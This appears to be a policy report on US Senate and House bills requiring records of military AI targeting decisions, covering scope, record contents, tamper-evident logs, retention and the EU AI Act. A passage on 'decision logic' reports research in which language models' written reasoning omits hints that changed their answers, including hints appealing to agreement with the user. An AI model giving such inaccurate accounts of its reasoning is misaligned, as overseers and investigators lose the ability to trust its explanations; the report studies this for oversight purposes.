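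The House has a separate bill, H.R. 8800, which members introduced on 13 May. The House Armed Services Committee approved it by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, MeriTalk reported. In an earlier subcommittee draft, section 1512 contained a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, and section 1513 covered the update of autonomy policy. Section 1513 is probably the source of the controls on planning and targeting software that Air & Space Forces Magazine described. Citations to these sections need the year as well as the number, because sections 1512 and 1513 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 are about the security of AI systems.

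The parties split over the war in Iran, not AI. The *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary*, published by the committee's Democrats, praised the committee's "strong bipartisan work". Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that the full House passed the bill by only 216 to 212 seven weeks after the committee vote, with most Democrats opposing it because of the war. Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before for the same reason. The main risk of putting an accountability mandate in the NDAA is that even a mandate both parties support can fail with the rest of the bill, though the NDAA is also the defence bill most likely to pass in any given year.

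The negotiated text came out on 8 December. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) describes it as a product of the Senate committee's bill and the version that the House passed in July. The result, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, also carries measures on water projects, forests and the State Department. Its first two titles, on procurement and research, contain four sections whose headings mention autonomy or AI:

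- Section 113 concerns standards for networked, autonomous weapons that defend against small drones.
- Section 226 concerns autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels.
- Section 234 is a pilot programme on automated data security tools for AI systems.
- Section 241 calls for a plan and a report on drone-centred reconnaissance units and autonomous capabilities.

None of these headings suggests a duty to log targeting decisions or count errors. The "test and evaluation repository" in section 217 belongs to the centre that manages the Pentagon's test ranges and is separate from the Senate committee's incident repository. Section 212 deals with the testing director's deputies and the availability of the office's annual reports. It could matter to outsiders because those reports are among the few regular public assessments of how US weapons perform.

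Policy provisions on AI tend to appear in later titles, as the House subcommittee's did. To find out whether the Senate framework survived, a legislator can look for its records duty and incident repository there, and then in the joint explanatory statement, where negotiators explain what they changed and often list what they left out. Sometimes they replace a legal duty with a request for a briefing, which the Pentagon can satisfy in an hour and which creates no continuing record.

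Over the summer it was not certain that President Trump would sign the defence bill. He had said he would sign no other legislation until he received the SAVE America Act, a voting bill, and House Republicans planned to attach that act to the defence bill, as Lee reported. None of the negotiated bill's nine divisions has that name.

### Rules in other countries and under international law

The European Union already imposes many of the duties that a targeting mandate would need, but not for military systems. Under its AI Act of 2024, companies that supply high-risk civilian systems must build them to record events automatically and must report serious incidents to the authorities. Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act will not require logs from software used only to rank people for attack, although it will require them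 from software that ranks job applicants. The Act could still help indirectly, because a company that sells the same product to a police force and an army must meet the civilian rules for it, which makes it harder to argue that logging is technically impossible.

The United Kingdom relies on a Ministry of Defence policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, not only in weapons, and so avoids the US directive's gap between weapons and decision-support software. Senior officers are responsible for it in each part of the ministry, and project teams must assess ethical and safety risks throughout a system's life. But the ministry can change the policy as easily as the Pentagon can change its directive, and JSP 936 gives Parliament no right to see logs or error rates.

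The closest international match to the US principles is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 countries have endorsed. Endorsing states undertake to make the methods, data sources and documentation of military AI auditable by their own defence personnel. They also promise senior oversight of "high-consequence applications", a term Gillibrand's bill also uses. The declaration is not binding, and a state could keep all of its promises without disclosing anything to courts, legislatures or victims' families.

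Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful. The United States has not joined, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. It is debatable whether the article covers decision-support software, since a state can claim that a database or a map is not a means of warfare. The check takes place before a weapon is used, and the article does not require a state to record what happens afterwards.

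A new agreement is possible but some years away. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva decided to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not settled whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a slower process leading to a non-binding agreement. Even a strong text might not cover Maven or Lavender, because a person formally approves the target in both systems.

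## Deciding which systems and decisions are covered

A logging mandate has to specify which software it covers. Two of the June 2026 bills in the U.S. Senate define that scope differently. Kirsten Gillibrand's S. 4656 covers uses of AI, whatever the product, while Adam Schiff's HALO Act covers weapon systems. As a result, Gillibrand's bill would apply to Maven and Schiff's probably would not, although both senators want records of how the military chooses its targets.

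### Uses and weapons

Section 3(a)(2) of Gillibrand's bill lists the categories of "high-consequence" AI that need senior approval, and therefore logging, before the military uses them in operations. One category is AI "used in support of lethal targeting decisions, including intelligence fusion or target recommendation". Intelligence fusion means combining information from several sources, which is much of what Maven does. Coverage depends on what people do with a product, so a company could not avoid it by calling the product a dashboard.

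The list in section 3(a)(2) leaves out "military decision support in time-sensitive operations" and essential logistics, both of which are in the bill's own definition of the term. A Secretary of Defense could therefore treat those two as optional.

The HALO Act applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action". Maven does most of these things, but this wording covers it only if it is a weapon system. Section 10 exempts systems "that are not weapon systems" from four sections of the bill, including the one that requires targeting records.

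Neither bill defines "weapon system". A Pentagon lawyer could apply the term to the missile alone, or to the missile together with the software that chose its target. The HALO Act supports both readings. Its semi-autonomous category includes weapons that cue potential targets to operators, which suggests the wider meaning. But if targeting software were already a weapon system, the Act's exemption for everything that isn't a weapon system would matter much less, which suggests the narrower one.

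That exemption may also be broader than Schiff intended. Section 7 of the act restricts how the Pentagon uses AI to track and profile people, and it expressly applies to intelligence analysis and logistics. Software for those jobs is almost never a weapon, so the exemption would cancel most of the restrictions. Schiff could fix this by removing section 7 from the list of exempted sections.

The Pentagon's definitions may change soon. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a public announcement. Both bills would write their definitions into law, but if a mandate borrowed the directive's definitions, including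 any later amendments, the Pentagon could change the mandate's coverage every year.

### Four products

The table shows how the two bills would treat four products that the Pentagon might buy.

| Product | Gillibrand, S. 4656 | Schiff, HALO Act |
|---|---|---|
| Target-list generator | Senior approval and logging | Probably no records or review, but reports to Congress on significant use |
| General-purpose language model used for planning | Senior approval and logging when it supports lethal targeting | Same as for the target-list generator |
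| Loitering munition | Depends on whether it has an autonomous mode | Records and testing; senior review depends on what it can do |
| Missile-defence interceptor | Approval and logging if it can select its own targets | Testing, but no records or review if it meets three conditions |

**A target-list generator** ranks people or objects for attack, as Israeli officers said Lavender did. Such a system clearly fits Gillibrand's phrase "target recommendation".

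The HALO Act might not cover a target generator, either because the generator is not a weapon or because section 10(e) exempts it. That section exempts systems whose "sole purpose and outcome" is to find possible targets with no further "intervention by or communication with" an operator. Software that also ranks its targets or suggests weapons has more than one purpose, so it should not qualify. It is less clear whether software that only identifies targets qualifies. Displaying its list to an operator could count as communication and rule out the exemption. But the phrase may only mean that the software compiles the list unaided, in which case the exemption would favour the software that people supervise least.

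The act's twice-yearly reports to Congress, which must also cover civilian casualties, have no such exemptions. The Pentagon would have to assess the generator's performance even though it would not have been required to keep the logs needed for a sound assessment.

A general-purpose language model is harder to classify by use. Staff might ask the same model in one morning to summarise reports on a suspected missile launcher, plan the refuelling of the strike aircraft and draft a leave policy. Gillibrand's bill covers the summary but not the leave policy. The refuelling plan supports a strike but arguably not a targeting decision. Since nobody can reliably sort these requests in advance, a unit would do better to log every session on its operational networks and pick out the relevant ones later.

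The HALO Act would exempt the model as long as it only advises. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a harder case, which the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", where AI systems plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. The article says it is unclear where such systems fit in the Pentagon's categories. If one could order a drone to fire without a person's approval, the two together would select and engage targets, and a lawyer could reasonably call the pair an autonomous weapon.

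**A loitering munition** is a drone with a warhead that can circle an area before diving onto a target. Just Security gives three examples. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 relied largely on a human pilot but could keep chasing a selected target if the link to the pilot failed. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still decides on each attack. The Israeli Harpy has been able to find and attack radars by itself since the early 1990s.

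Under Gillibrand's bill, if the manufacturer of the Altius includes an autonomous mode and the Army locks that mode, lawyers could argue that the weapon is either autonomous or semi-autonomous. The bill defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do, but its exception for semi-autonomous weapons depends on whether any mode is "intended" to be autonomous. The category matters because an autonomous Altius used for attack would need a joint resolution of Congress.

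The HALO Act avoids this problem for records because it requires them for both kinds of weapon. The problem remains for senior review, because a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt only if it lacks the "capability" to function as an autonomous one. The act also defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, *or* engage" targets by itself, whereas Gillibrand's bill and the directive use "select *and* engage". Taken literally, this definition covers a missile that can only recognise a tank by itself, even though the act lists identifying targets among the things semi-autonomous weapons do.

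Operators of semi-autonomous weapons may also select a "specific target group", which Gillibrand's bill does not define. Schiff's definition allows a particular formation of tanks but not every tank of a given model. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. Neither bill settles whether the drones may then hunt the tanks individually.

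Missile-defence interceptors often have to fire within seconds. The US Patriot, which launches missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles, can engage automatically under an operator's supervision. Gillibrand's bill would treat that mode as high-consequence and require approval and logging. It would permit the mode for defending staffed bases and crewed ships or vehicles. Another exception covers "Interception of surface-to-air missiles", which literally means shooting down the missiles that threaten aircraft. Gillibrand probably meant interception *by* such missiles. As the bill stands, a Patriot battery protecting a city might need a joint resolution to use its automatic mode.

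The HALO Act exempts defensive systems from most of its requirements when there is too little time for a person to authorise each shot. To qualify, a system must be for use "exclusively" against incoming munitions, and death or serious injury must not be a reasonably foreseeable result. The Patriot fails the exclusivity condition because it also fires at aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. One battery had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, so even a system that fires only at targets it classifies as missiles can foreseeably kill people.

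The second line of this exemption reads only "unmanned aircraft systems". Schiff probably meant systems that defend against drones, but the wording exempts the drones themselves, which could include some loitering munitions.

### Urgent defence, cyber operations and waivers

Urgent defence can reasonably be exempt from human approval of each shot, because a crew waiting for permission may die. That reason doesn't apply to logging, which takes none of the crew's time. The crew of the USS Vincennes had only minutes to decide whether to fire, and the ship's Aegis system still recorded its data automatically. The HALO Act puts human control and record-keeping in the same section, so its exemption removes both. Gillibrand's exceptions for local defence apply only to her ban on autonomous weapons, so the logging duty remains.

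Schiff's exemption also applies "in cases where" time is short, which could mean a single engagement or a whole class of systems. Deciding by class makes more sense, because engineers have to build the recorder before anyone knows how much warning a crew will get. The act also requires senior review of otherwise exempt defensive weapons if they cover densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. A mobile battery could move in and out of such areas, so the Pentagon would need to review it before first deploying it near a town.

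The bills disagree on cyber operations. Gillibrand's bill covers AI that supports operations likely to have effects outside the Pentagon's own networks. Schiff's HALO Act exempts "cyberspace capabilities", a term it does not define, from most of its rules. This exemption is in line with Pentagon policy, which already exempted cyber weapons before the 2023 rewrite, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. But an AI agent that picks which power station to disable can endanger hospital patients just as a badly chosen bomb can. Gillibrand's test is better for such cases because it is based on an operation's likely effects, and it still excludes routine defence of the Pentagon's own networks.

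A waiver has much the same effect as an exemption, but an official grants it later. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would let the Secretary waive its limits on autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances". John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, would prefer to require a vote in Congress on each such system, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association called the exceptions in Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bills "very strict", but he expected a determined Pentagon to find a way around Congress. A drafter who accepts waivers can still bar officials from waiving the record-keeping duty, so that the unusual cases are recorded.

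### Systems in use and software updates

A mandate that covered only future purchases would miss Maven, which every US combatant command already uses. The HALO Act expressly covers older systems. It would take effect 180 days after becoming law, and the Pentagon would have another 180 days to review every covered weapon in use and stop using those that fail.

Gillibrand's text is less clear about systems already in use. A high-consequence application "may not be approved for operational deployment" until a senior official finds that it meets the requirements, and the Pentagon could argue that Maven already has its approval. But the bill defines operational deployment as *use* in a real mission, so each new mission might count as a deployment. The section on contractors gives the Pentagon 90 days to add a reporting clause to existing contracts, but the bill sets no similar deadline for existing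 software, which supports the Pentagon's argument. A sentence setting such a deadline would resolve the question.

Software also changes after the military approves it. Under section 4(d) of the HALO Act, a variant of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "materially differ" from those of the approved version. The rule sensibly applies even when the code stays the same, because a model that works well on desert imagery may fail in a city. Moving the model there could require a new review.

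The act does not define "materially". For software that detects missile launchers, an update that stops the program from crashing hardly needs a review, while one that adds fuel tankers as a type of target clearly does. Retraining the model on pictures of launchers under tarpaulins is a harder case, because the software's purpose stays the same but any of its labels might change.

Reviewing every retraining would be slow. If a supplier retrained a model every month and each senior review took three months, three newer versions would be waiting when officials approved the first. Delay can also be dangerous, because an update may correct a known error. The HALO Act requires reviewers to check that a weapon's software can change quickly enough to fix unintended behaviour. In September, new Pentagon guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures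 for AI-assisted software development*).

Section 6(d) of the act is more practical for smaller changes. It requires tests after a weapon enters service to confirm that updates have not weakened critical safety features, but it does not require senior officials to review each update. A drafter could require a version number and a standard test for every update, and reserve senior review for new target types, new environments or a marked drop in test results.

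Gillibrand's bill has no equivalent rule for decision-support software. It requires certificates for weapons to list substantial modifications since the last certificate, but does not specify when a modification requires a new one. So neither bill would clearly require a new review if a contractor replaced the language model inside Maven. NSPM-11 offers some precedent for wording a fix. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a law firm's summary of the memorandum, quotes the phrase "materially modify" from its terms on AI systems.

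### How wide the scope should be

The case for a narrow scope is mainly about speed. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* reported that on the day Gillibrand announced her bill, Trump signed an executive order that called for the rapid deployment of AI against "any and all threats" and rejected "overly burdensome regulation". Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reported that a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force made a similar argument in October, saying that because the threat moves fast, the task force would not put up with "a slow-moving bureaucracy".

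Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande add a military reason in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which is that Russia already uses an autonomous attack drone, the V2U, in Ukraine and learns from every engagement. They write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and want US forces to start experimenting in their own exercises.

A narrow scope would also save resources, above all senior officials' time. Only a handful of officials are senior enough to give the approvals that Gillibrand's bill requires. "Intelligence fusion" could describe hundreds of tools, including ordinary digital maps, and an official approving hundreds of applications will read few of them carefully. Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, doubts the value of these approvals. He told Responsible Statecraft that one eligible official, Under Secretary Emil Michael, is a former Uber executive.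 Michael has also strongly advocated military uses of AI, according to the article.

Supporters of a wide scope argue that software now does much of the target selection. Bondar and Mande want the directive to treat software that commands weapons as a weapon system. Their definition of an autonomous weapon would include any "agent" that can select and engage targets by itself, whether it runs inside a drone or on a server. This definition would still exclude Maven as long as a person approves each target. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the House Armed Services Committee has proposed broader wording that covers systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force".

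A narrow scope would also affect what companies sell. Just Security observes that defence contractors tend to describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. If the law covered only weapons, a supplier could sell the target-finding software separately from the drone. If the software then mislabelled a water tanker as a launcher, the drone's log would correctly show that an operator had entered the tanker's coordinates, but the law would not require any record of the label that misled them.

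Covering a wide range of systems and decisions may cause less delay than opponents fear. Becca Wasser of Bloomberg Economics told Defense One that Gillibrand's bill largely codifies "long-standing norms" and that guidelines would help AI companies focus on the best uses. Her point about norms is more convincing for testing and legal review, which careful programmes already do, than for a new requirement that an under secretary sign off.

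The scope can differ from one duty to another. Approvals delay units, so Congress could require them only for autonomous weapons and for software that recommends people or places to attack. Automatic logging causes no delay once it is built, so it could apply to everything covered by the House committee's wording. That wording would need tightening, because even a weather forecast can "materially influence" a strike. The committee's own examples, which include target development and engagement recommendation, are easier for a programme manager to apply. Congress could reduce disputes over coverage by adopting a closed list of such functions and requiring the Pentagon to propose additions each year.

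## Recording a targeting decision and protecting the record

Of the two main U.S. Senate bills, Adam Schiff's HALO Act is more specific about what a targeting record must contain. Section 3(b)(2)(C) requires each covered system to keep records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions", in enough detail for someone to review compliance after an engagement. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656, requires logging and record retention "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review", as appropriate to the application.

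Schiff's test is narrower than it looks. An honest mistake can comply with every rule, so a record that proves compliance may not explain the mistake. The test also concerns reviews after an engagement, so a programme office could discard the nominations that reviewers rejected. Nobody could then tell how often reviewers disagree with the software. Gillibrand's wording is broader, but an official applies it before deployment, when there may be no real records to inspect.

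### One nomination, field by field

The opening example, in which software labelled a water tanker a missile launcher, can illustrate what an adequate record might contain. The entries are fictional.

| Field | Entry for the truck |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Nomination 0417, displayed at 14:02:10 |
| Inputs and their age | Video frame, 2 seconds old; file on the warehouse, last checked 26 months ago |
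| Model version and settings | Detector 7.3; displays labels that score 0.60 or more |
| Output and confidence | "Missile launcher", 0.62; "tanker truck", 0.31 |
| What the reviewer saw | Box and label on the video; no score; no warning about the old file |
| Review | Image open for 11 seconds, then accepted |
| Changes | Label unchanged; position moved by 4 metres |
| Supporting evidence | Analyst's note 88, based on nomination 0417 |
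| Approver | Commander's name, 14:20, with the target folder, damage estimate and legal advice as they stood then |
| Outcome | Direct hit (same day); water tanker (inquiry, nine days later) |

To show the age of an input, a record needs both the date someone collected the information and the date someone last confirmed it. Officers reportedly created the coordinates for the school in Minab from outdated data, so a record that dated only the coordinates would have made old information look current. The HALO Act requires systems to show operators, in real time or close to it, messages about the quality and sufficiency of the systems' data. Storing those messages would take very little space and would let investigators see which warnings a reviewer received and dismissed.

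A version number may not identify a model, because a contractor can change the file without changing the number. The record should therefore include a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from the file. For a language model, the record should include more than a hash. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents log the inputs, the tools an agent used and their parameters, the outputs and the results. Some products also use another company's model, as Maven does with Claude. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a compliance guide for hiring software, asks whether the log identifies such outside components and what they returned.

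The log has to show which views the reviewer opened, because what the reviewer saw can matter as much as what the software computed. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from a German defence company and a research institute, sketches a periscope display that warns the user when a ship's classification is uncertain. In one example, the software can't reliably classify a fishing boat as military or civilian. A heatmap, which marks the parts of the image that influenced the result, shows that the boat's harpoon raised the military score. A reviewer who looked only at the label would not know this.

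The review time is weaker evidence. The eleven seconds measure how long the image was open, and the operator may have spent part of that time on the radio. A unit that expects inspectors to check this field can also leave images open for longer. Very short times are still informative, because nobody can compare three sources in two seconds. The field for changes should hold the old value, the new value and a reason, because override rates are calculated from it.

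The HALO Act also requires the record to identify the "designated commander", but it defines this person as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. That could be a general who knew nothing about the truck. The record should also identify the officer who approved the strike.

The supporting evidence in the table is the analyst's note that relied on the software's own label. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a format for battle-management software that could expose this reliance, because each message includes the hashes of the messages it drew on. The format works only if every program uses the same messaging system. Maven draws on so many data sources that some links would probably be missing, and an analyst who types a note by hand would also have to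 enter its source.

Solozobov surveyed more than 25 logging formats and found none that combined the model's output, the rules applied to it, the links between systems and any human override. Solozobov's own format combines all four, but it has no reported military use, and the evidence that it would work at scale comes from published benchmarks of other systems. The Pentagon would therefore have to specify a format. If it let each vendor choose one, investigators would have to translate between formats after every strike.

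### What "decision logic" can mean

The phrase "decision logic" suits older software. A program that flags every vehicle over 12 metres long near a known launch site can log that rule. A neural network computes its output from millions or billions of numbers set during training, so it has no such rule to log. An engineer could save every step of the calculation and still not know why the network classified a truck as a launcher.

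Both bills allow for this problem elsewhere. Gillibrand's gives the responsible commanders information about the basis for the software's recommendations "to the extent technically feasible", and the HALO Act calls for systems to be explainable "to the greatest extent possible". But the HALO Act's duty to record decision logic has no such qualification. A programme office that cannot meet it literally will probably look for something easy that appears to meet it, such as asking a language model to write down its reasons.

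Language models can write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may leave out what drove the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined calculation with something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

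Researchers have measured such omissions by planting a hint in a question and, when the hint changes the model's answer, checking whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In tests from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with public weights and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Across those models, the rate was only 53.9 per cent for hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user. In targeting, a staff officer might tell the model that a launcher is probably nearby. The model might then call the truck a launcher because of that remark, but mention only the truck's length and shape in its written reasons.

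The percentages depend partly on method. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that tests with hints can overstate the problem, and Young notes that three ways of classifying the same replies gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Newer models may behave differently. Barez and colleagues still support using written reasoning for communication and monitoring, provided people verify it before treating it as an explanation. Young's results suggest keeping all of the written reasoning, because the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5 per cent of it but in only 28.6 per cent of their answers to the user.

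Re-running the model is better evidence, but the rerun may not give the same answer. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one prompt to a language model 1,000 times with the randomness setting at zero. The model produced 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens (the fragments of text that models write in). The answers differed because the load on the server kept changing, which affected how the server grouped requests and therefore how it rounded numbers. With software that removes this effect, all 1,000 answers matched, but a change of chip or software version can still alter the result. To repeat a decision exactly, the Pentagon would have to preserve the model, the software that ran it and access to the same type of chip.

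Image detectors should be easier to check, because a tiny rounding difference can change the label only when a score is very close to the threshold. The truck scored 0.62 against a threshold of 0.60, so a rerun on the same frame would almost certainly produce the same label.

Investigators can also change the input before they run the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that edits a prompt, collects 30 new answers and compares them with the originals. In one case the model Gemma misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 answers. After the system renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 answers, which suggests the names had misled it. A complete investigation cost about $1 to $2. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help an AI agent predict the effects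 of such edits.

An investigator could do the same with the image of the truck by removing the truck's shadow or the warehouse beside it and checking whether the label changes. Karvonen and colleagues worked with text, so someone would first have to test the method on military imagery.

There is no agreed way to check heatmaps, which are a tempting alternative because they look like explanations. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that different tests of whether such explanations match the model's behaviour can rank the same two in opposite orders. A contractor could therefore choose the test that favours its own heatmaps.

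Rerunning a decision exactly may still not show whether it was reasonable. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) observes that many logs hold enough data to repeat a decision but not enough to judge whether the right data was available or the model suited the task. For the truck decision, the record would need a link to the detector's test results in similar terrain.

Congress could define decision logic as the inputs, model version, settings, scores, any written rules that turned the scores into a recommendation, and a preserved copy of the model that investigators can rerun. Any reasons the model writes would be recorded as another output. Programme managers can comply with this definition and inspectors can check that they have, but it would not explain what happened inside the model.

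### Clocks and altered entries

If the operator's console ran 15 seconds behind the server, the log would show the operator accepting the label four seconds before the software displayed it, and an investigator might suspect forgery. An ordinary computer clock can drift by a second or more a day, so computers regularly correct their clocks against a reference. Military systems often use the GPS signal, which an enemy may jam or fake. Each device should therefore log when it last synchronised its clock and how large the error might be. It should also number its entries so that their order is clear even if the times are wrong.

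To detect later changes, engineers can link the entries in a hash chain, in which each entry's fingerprint depends on both its contents and the previous fingerprint. A toy version starts from zero, multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the last three digits. The first entry is the confidence score, written as 62 out of 100.

| Entry | Original number | Stored fingerprint | Altered number | Recomputed fingerprint |
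|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confidence score | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| 2. Seconds of review | 11 | 933 | 41 | 963 |
| 3. Minutes until approval | 18 | 941 | 18 | 871 |

The second fingerprint comes from 31 × 62 + 11 = 1,933, which leaves 933. The third comes from 31 × 933 + 18 = 28,941, which leaves 941.

Suppose a forger changes the review time from 11 seconds to 41 to make the review look more careful. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 963 for the second entry instead of the stored 933. The forger could replace 933 with 963, but the third entry would then come to 871 instead of 941. If the forger replaced 941 too, the chain would be consistent again, and only someone who had kept a copy of the original 941 could detect the change.

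The chain is therefore useful against insiders only if someone else regularly receives the latest fingerprint. With a real hash function, the fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the entries behind it, so a unit could send it every hour to an office outside its chain of command, even if that office may not read the log.

The toy version is easy to cheat, since a review time of 1,011 seconds also gives 933. Cryptographers design real hash functions, such as SHA-256, so that nobody can feasibly find a second entry with the same fingerprint. A statute should require tamper evidence without naming a function, so that the Pentagon can replace one that turns out to be weak. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that secure audit logs are older than current AI systems, so Congress would be asking for existing technology.

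A hash chain cannot reveal that an entry was false from the start or that the system failed to log an event. If the console had wrongly recorded 41 seconds, every fingerprint would still match. The compliance guide for hiring software suggests further protections, including an alert when anyone tries to tamper with the log and defined rights to read or export it.

### Drones that lose contact

A drone may lose its link to the operator or, like a loitering munition, destroy itself in the attack. The HALO Act prohibits a drone that loses contact from selecting and attacking targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. To check compliance, an investigator needs to know what the operator selected, when the link failed and what the drone attacked.

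The control station can log the operator's selection, the drone's software version and the last message it received. To record the attack itself, the drone has to send a short report just before impact. A 1-kilobyte text report takes 0.8 seconds to send over a weak link of 10 kilobits a second, while a 50-kilobyte image takes 40 seconds. Designers can therefore have the drone send the text first and the image only if there is time.

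Jamming may block even the short message, and transmitting can reveal the drone's position, so a mandate has to accept some gaps. It can still require the station to log each gap and the unit to count them, because otherwise any missing record could be blamed on lost contact. A drone that returns to base can store a full record on board and upload it after landing.

An enemy who recovers a drone may also recover its memory. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a design in 1999 that limits what a captor can do with the log, and Solozobov includes it in the survey of formats. The device uses a new key for each entry and erases the old one. Someone who captures the device cannot read earlier entries, and cannot change them without leaving evidence, but can delete the log or add false entries to the end.

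### Storage and retention

Storage costs are a weak objection to recording nominations. A record with text, a still image and a screenshot might take 2 megabytes. At 1,000 nominations a day, the records would take 730 gigabytes a year, which fits on one inexpensive disk. Records of this size for all 13,000 targets that US forces reportedly struck with Maven's help would take 26 gigabytes.

Video takes up far more space. A feed of 5 megabits a second produces 54 gigabytes a day. One hundred such feeds would produce 5.4 terabytes a day and almost 2,000 terabytes a year.

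Keeping only 30 seconds of video around each nomination takes less storage. Each clip would take about 19 megabytes, so 1,000 nominations a day with their clips would need about 21 gigabytes, less than half of what one continuous feed takes. But software that saves clips only when it detects something leaves no evidence of what it missed. All eight hours of video from before the Kabul strike mattered to the investigation, and they would take 18 gigabytes at 5 megabits a second.

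Solozobov proposes three levels of detail: basic time and integrity data for every event, more context for a sample of events that cross a threshold, and a full record for high-stakes decisions. For targeting, this could mean keeping full records and the surrounding video for every nomination that leads to an attack, and shorter records for the rest. A random sample of the rest should also have full records, so that auditors can study cases that nobody thought important at the time.

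Storing the models also takes space, but each version only has to be stored once. A language model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte.

Deciding how long to keep the records is harder, and neither bill sets a period. Article 19 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, requires companies to keep logs for at least six months. A six-month period starting at the Minab strike would have ended in late August 2026, before the UN mission reported its findings in September. The public learned of Maven's role in the 2019 strike at Barisha only seven years later.

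US agencies generally need a schedule approved by the National Archives before they destroy federal records. But a schedule can allow short retention periods, and it applies only to records that exist. A drafter could require ten years' retention for the record of any nomination that led to an attack and a shorter period for the others. The drafter could also require agencies to suspend deletion whenever someone reports possible civilian harm. Ten years of the 2-megabyte records would take up about 7.3 terabytes.

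### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act is the closest civilian template for a logging duty. The Act exempts military systems, which *Recital 24* justifies partly on the grounds that defence policy is subject to public international law, but a drafter elsewhere can still learn from the article's wording.

Throughout a high-risk system's lifetime, its automatic logs must help identify risks, support monitoring after the system is on the market and let the organisations using it monitor its operation. Like Gillibrand's bill, the article states what the logs are for but doesn't specify what they must contain. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* argues that a company could serve these purposes and still be unable to identify which component of its system determined a disputed decision.

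Article 12 is much more precise about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. The log must contain at least four things:

- when each use started and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

A targeting law could copy this list almost word for word, but would need to add the model version, the confidence score, what the reviewers saw and for how long, and the outcome.

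For other high-risk systems, the European Commission has requested a logging standard, but *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* points out that the request only tells the standards bodies to cover everything in Article 12, so the law and the request each leave the details to the other. The standards bodies have still drafted a text, prEN 18229-1, and their consultation on it closed in August 2026. The United States could end up with the same gap if the Pentagon repeated the words of a statute in its directive and contracting officers then repeated the directive.

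The EU also gave people a right to an explanation before requiring the logs that might support one. Since August 2026, the right has covered certain decisions based on a first group of high-risk systems, which includes credit scoring. A July 2026 amendment postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 12, which requires logging, will now apply to the first group from December 2027, 16 months after the right took effect, and to the rest from August 2028.

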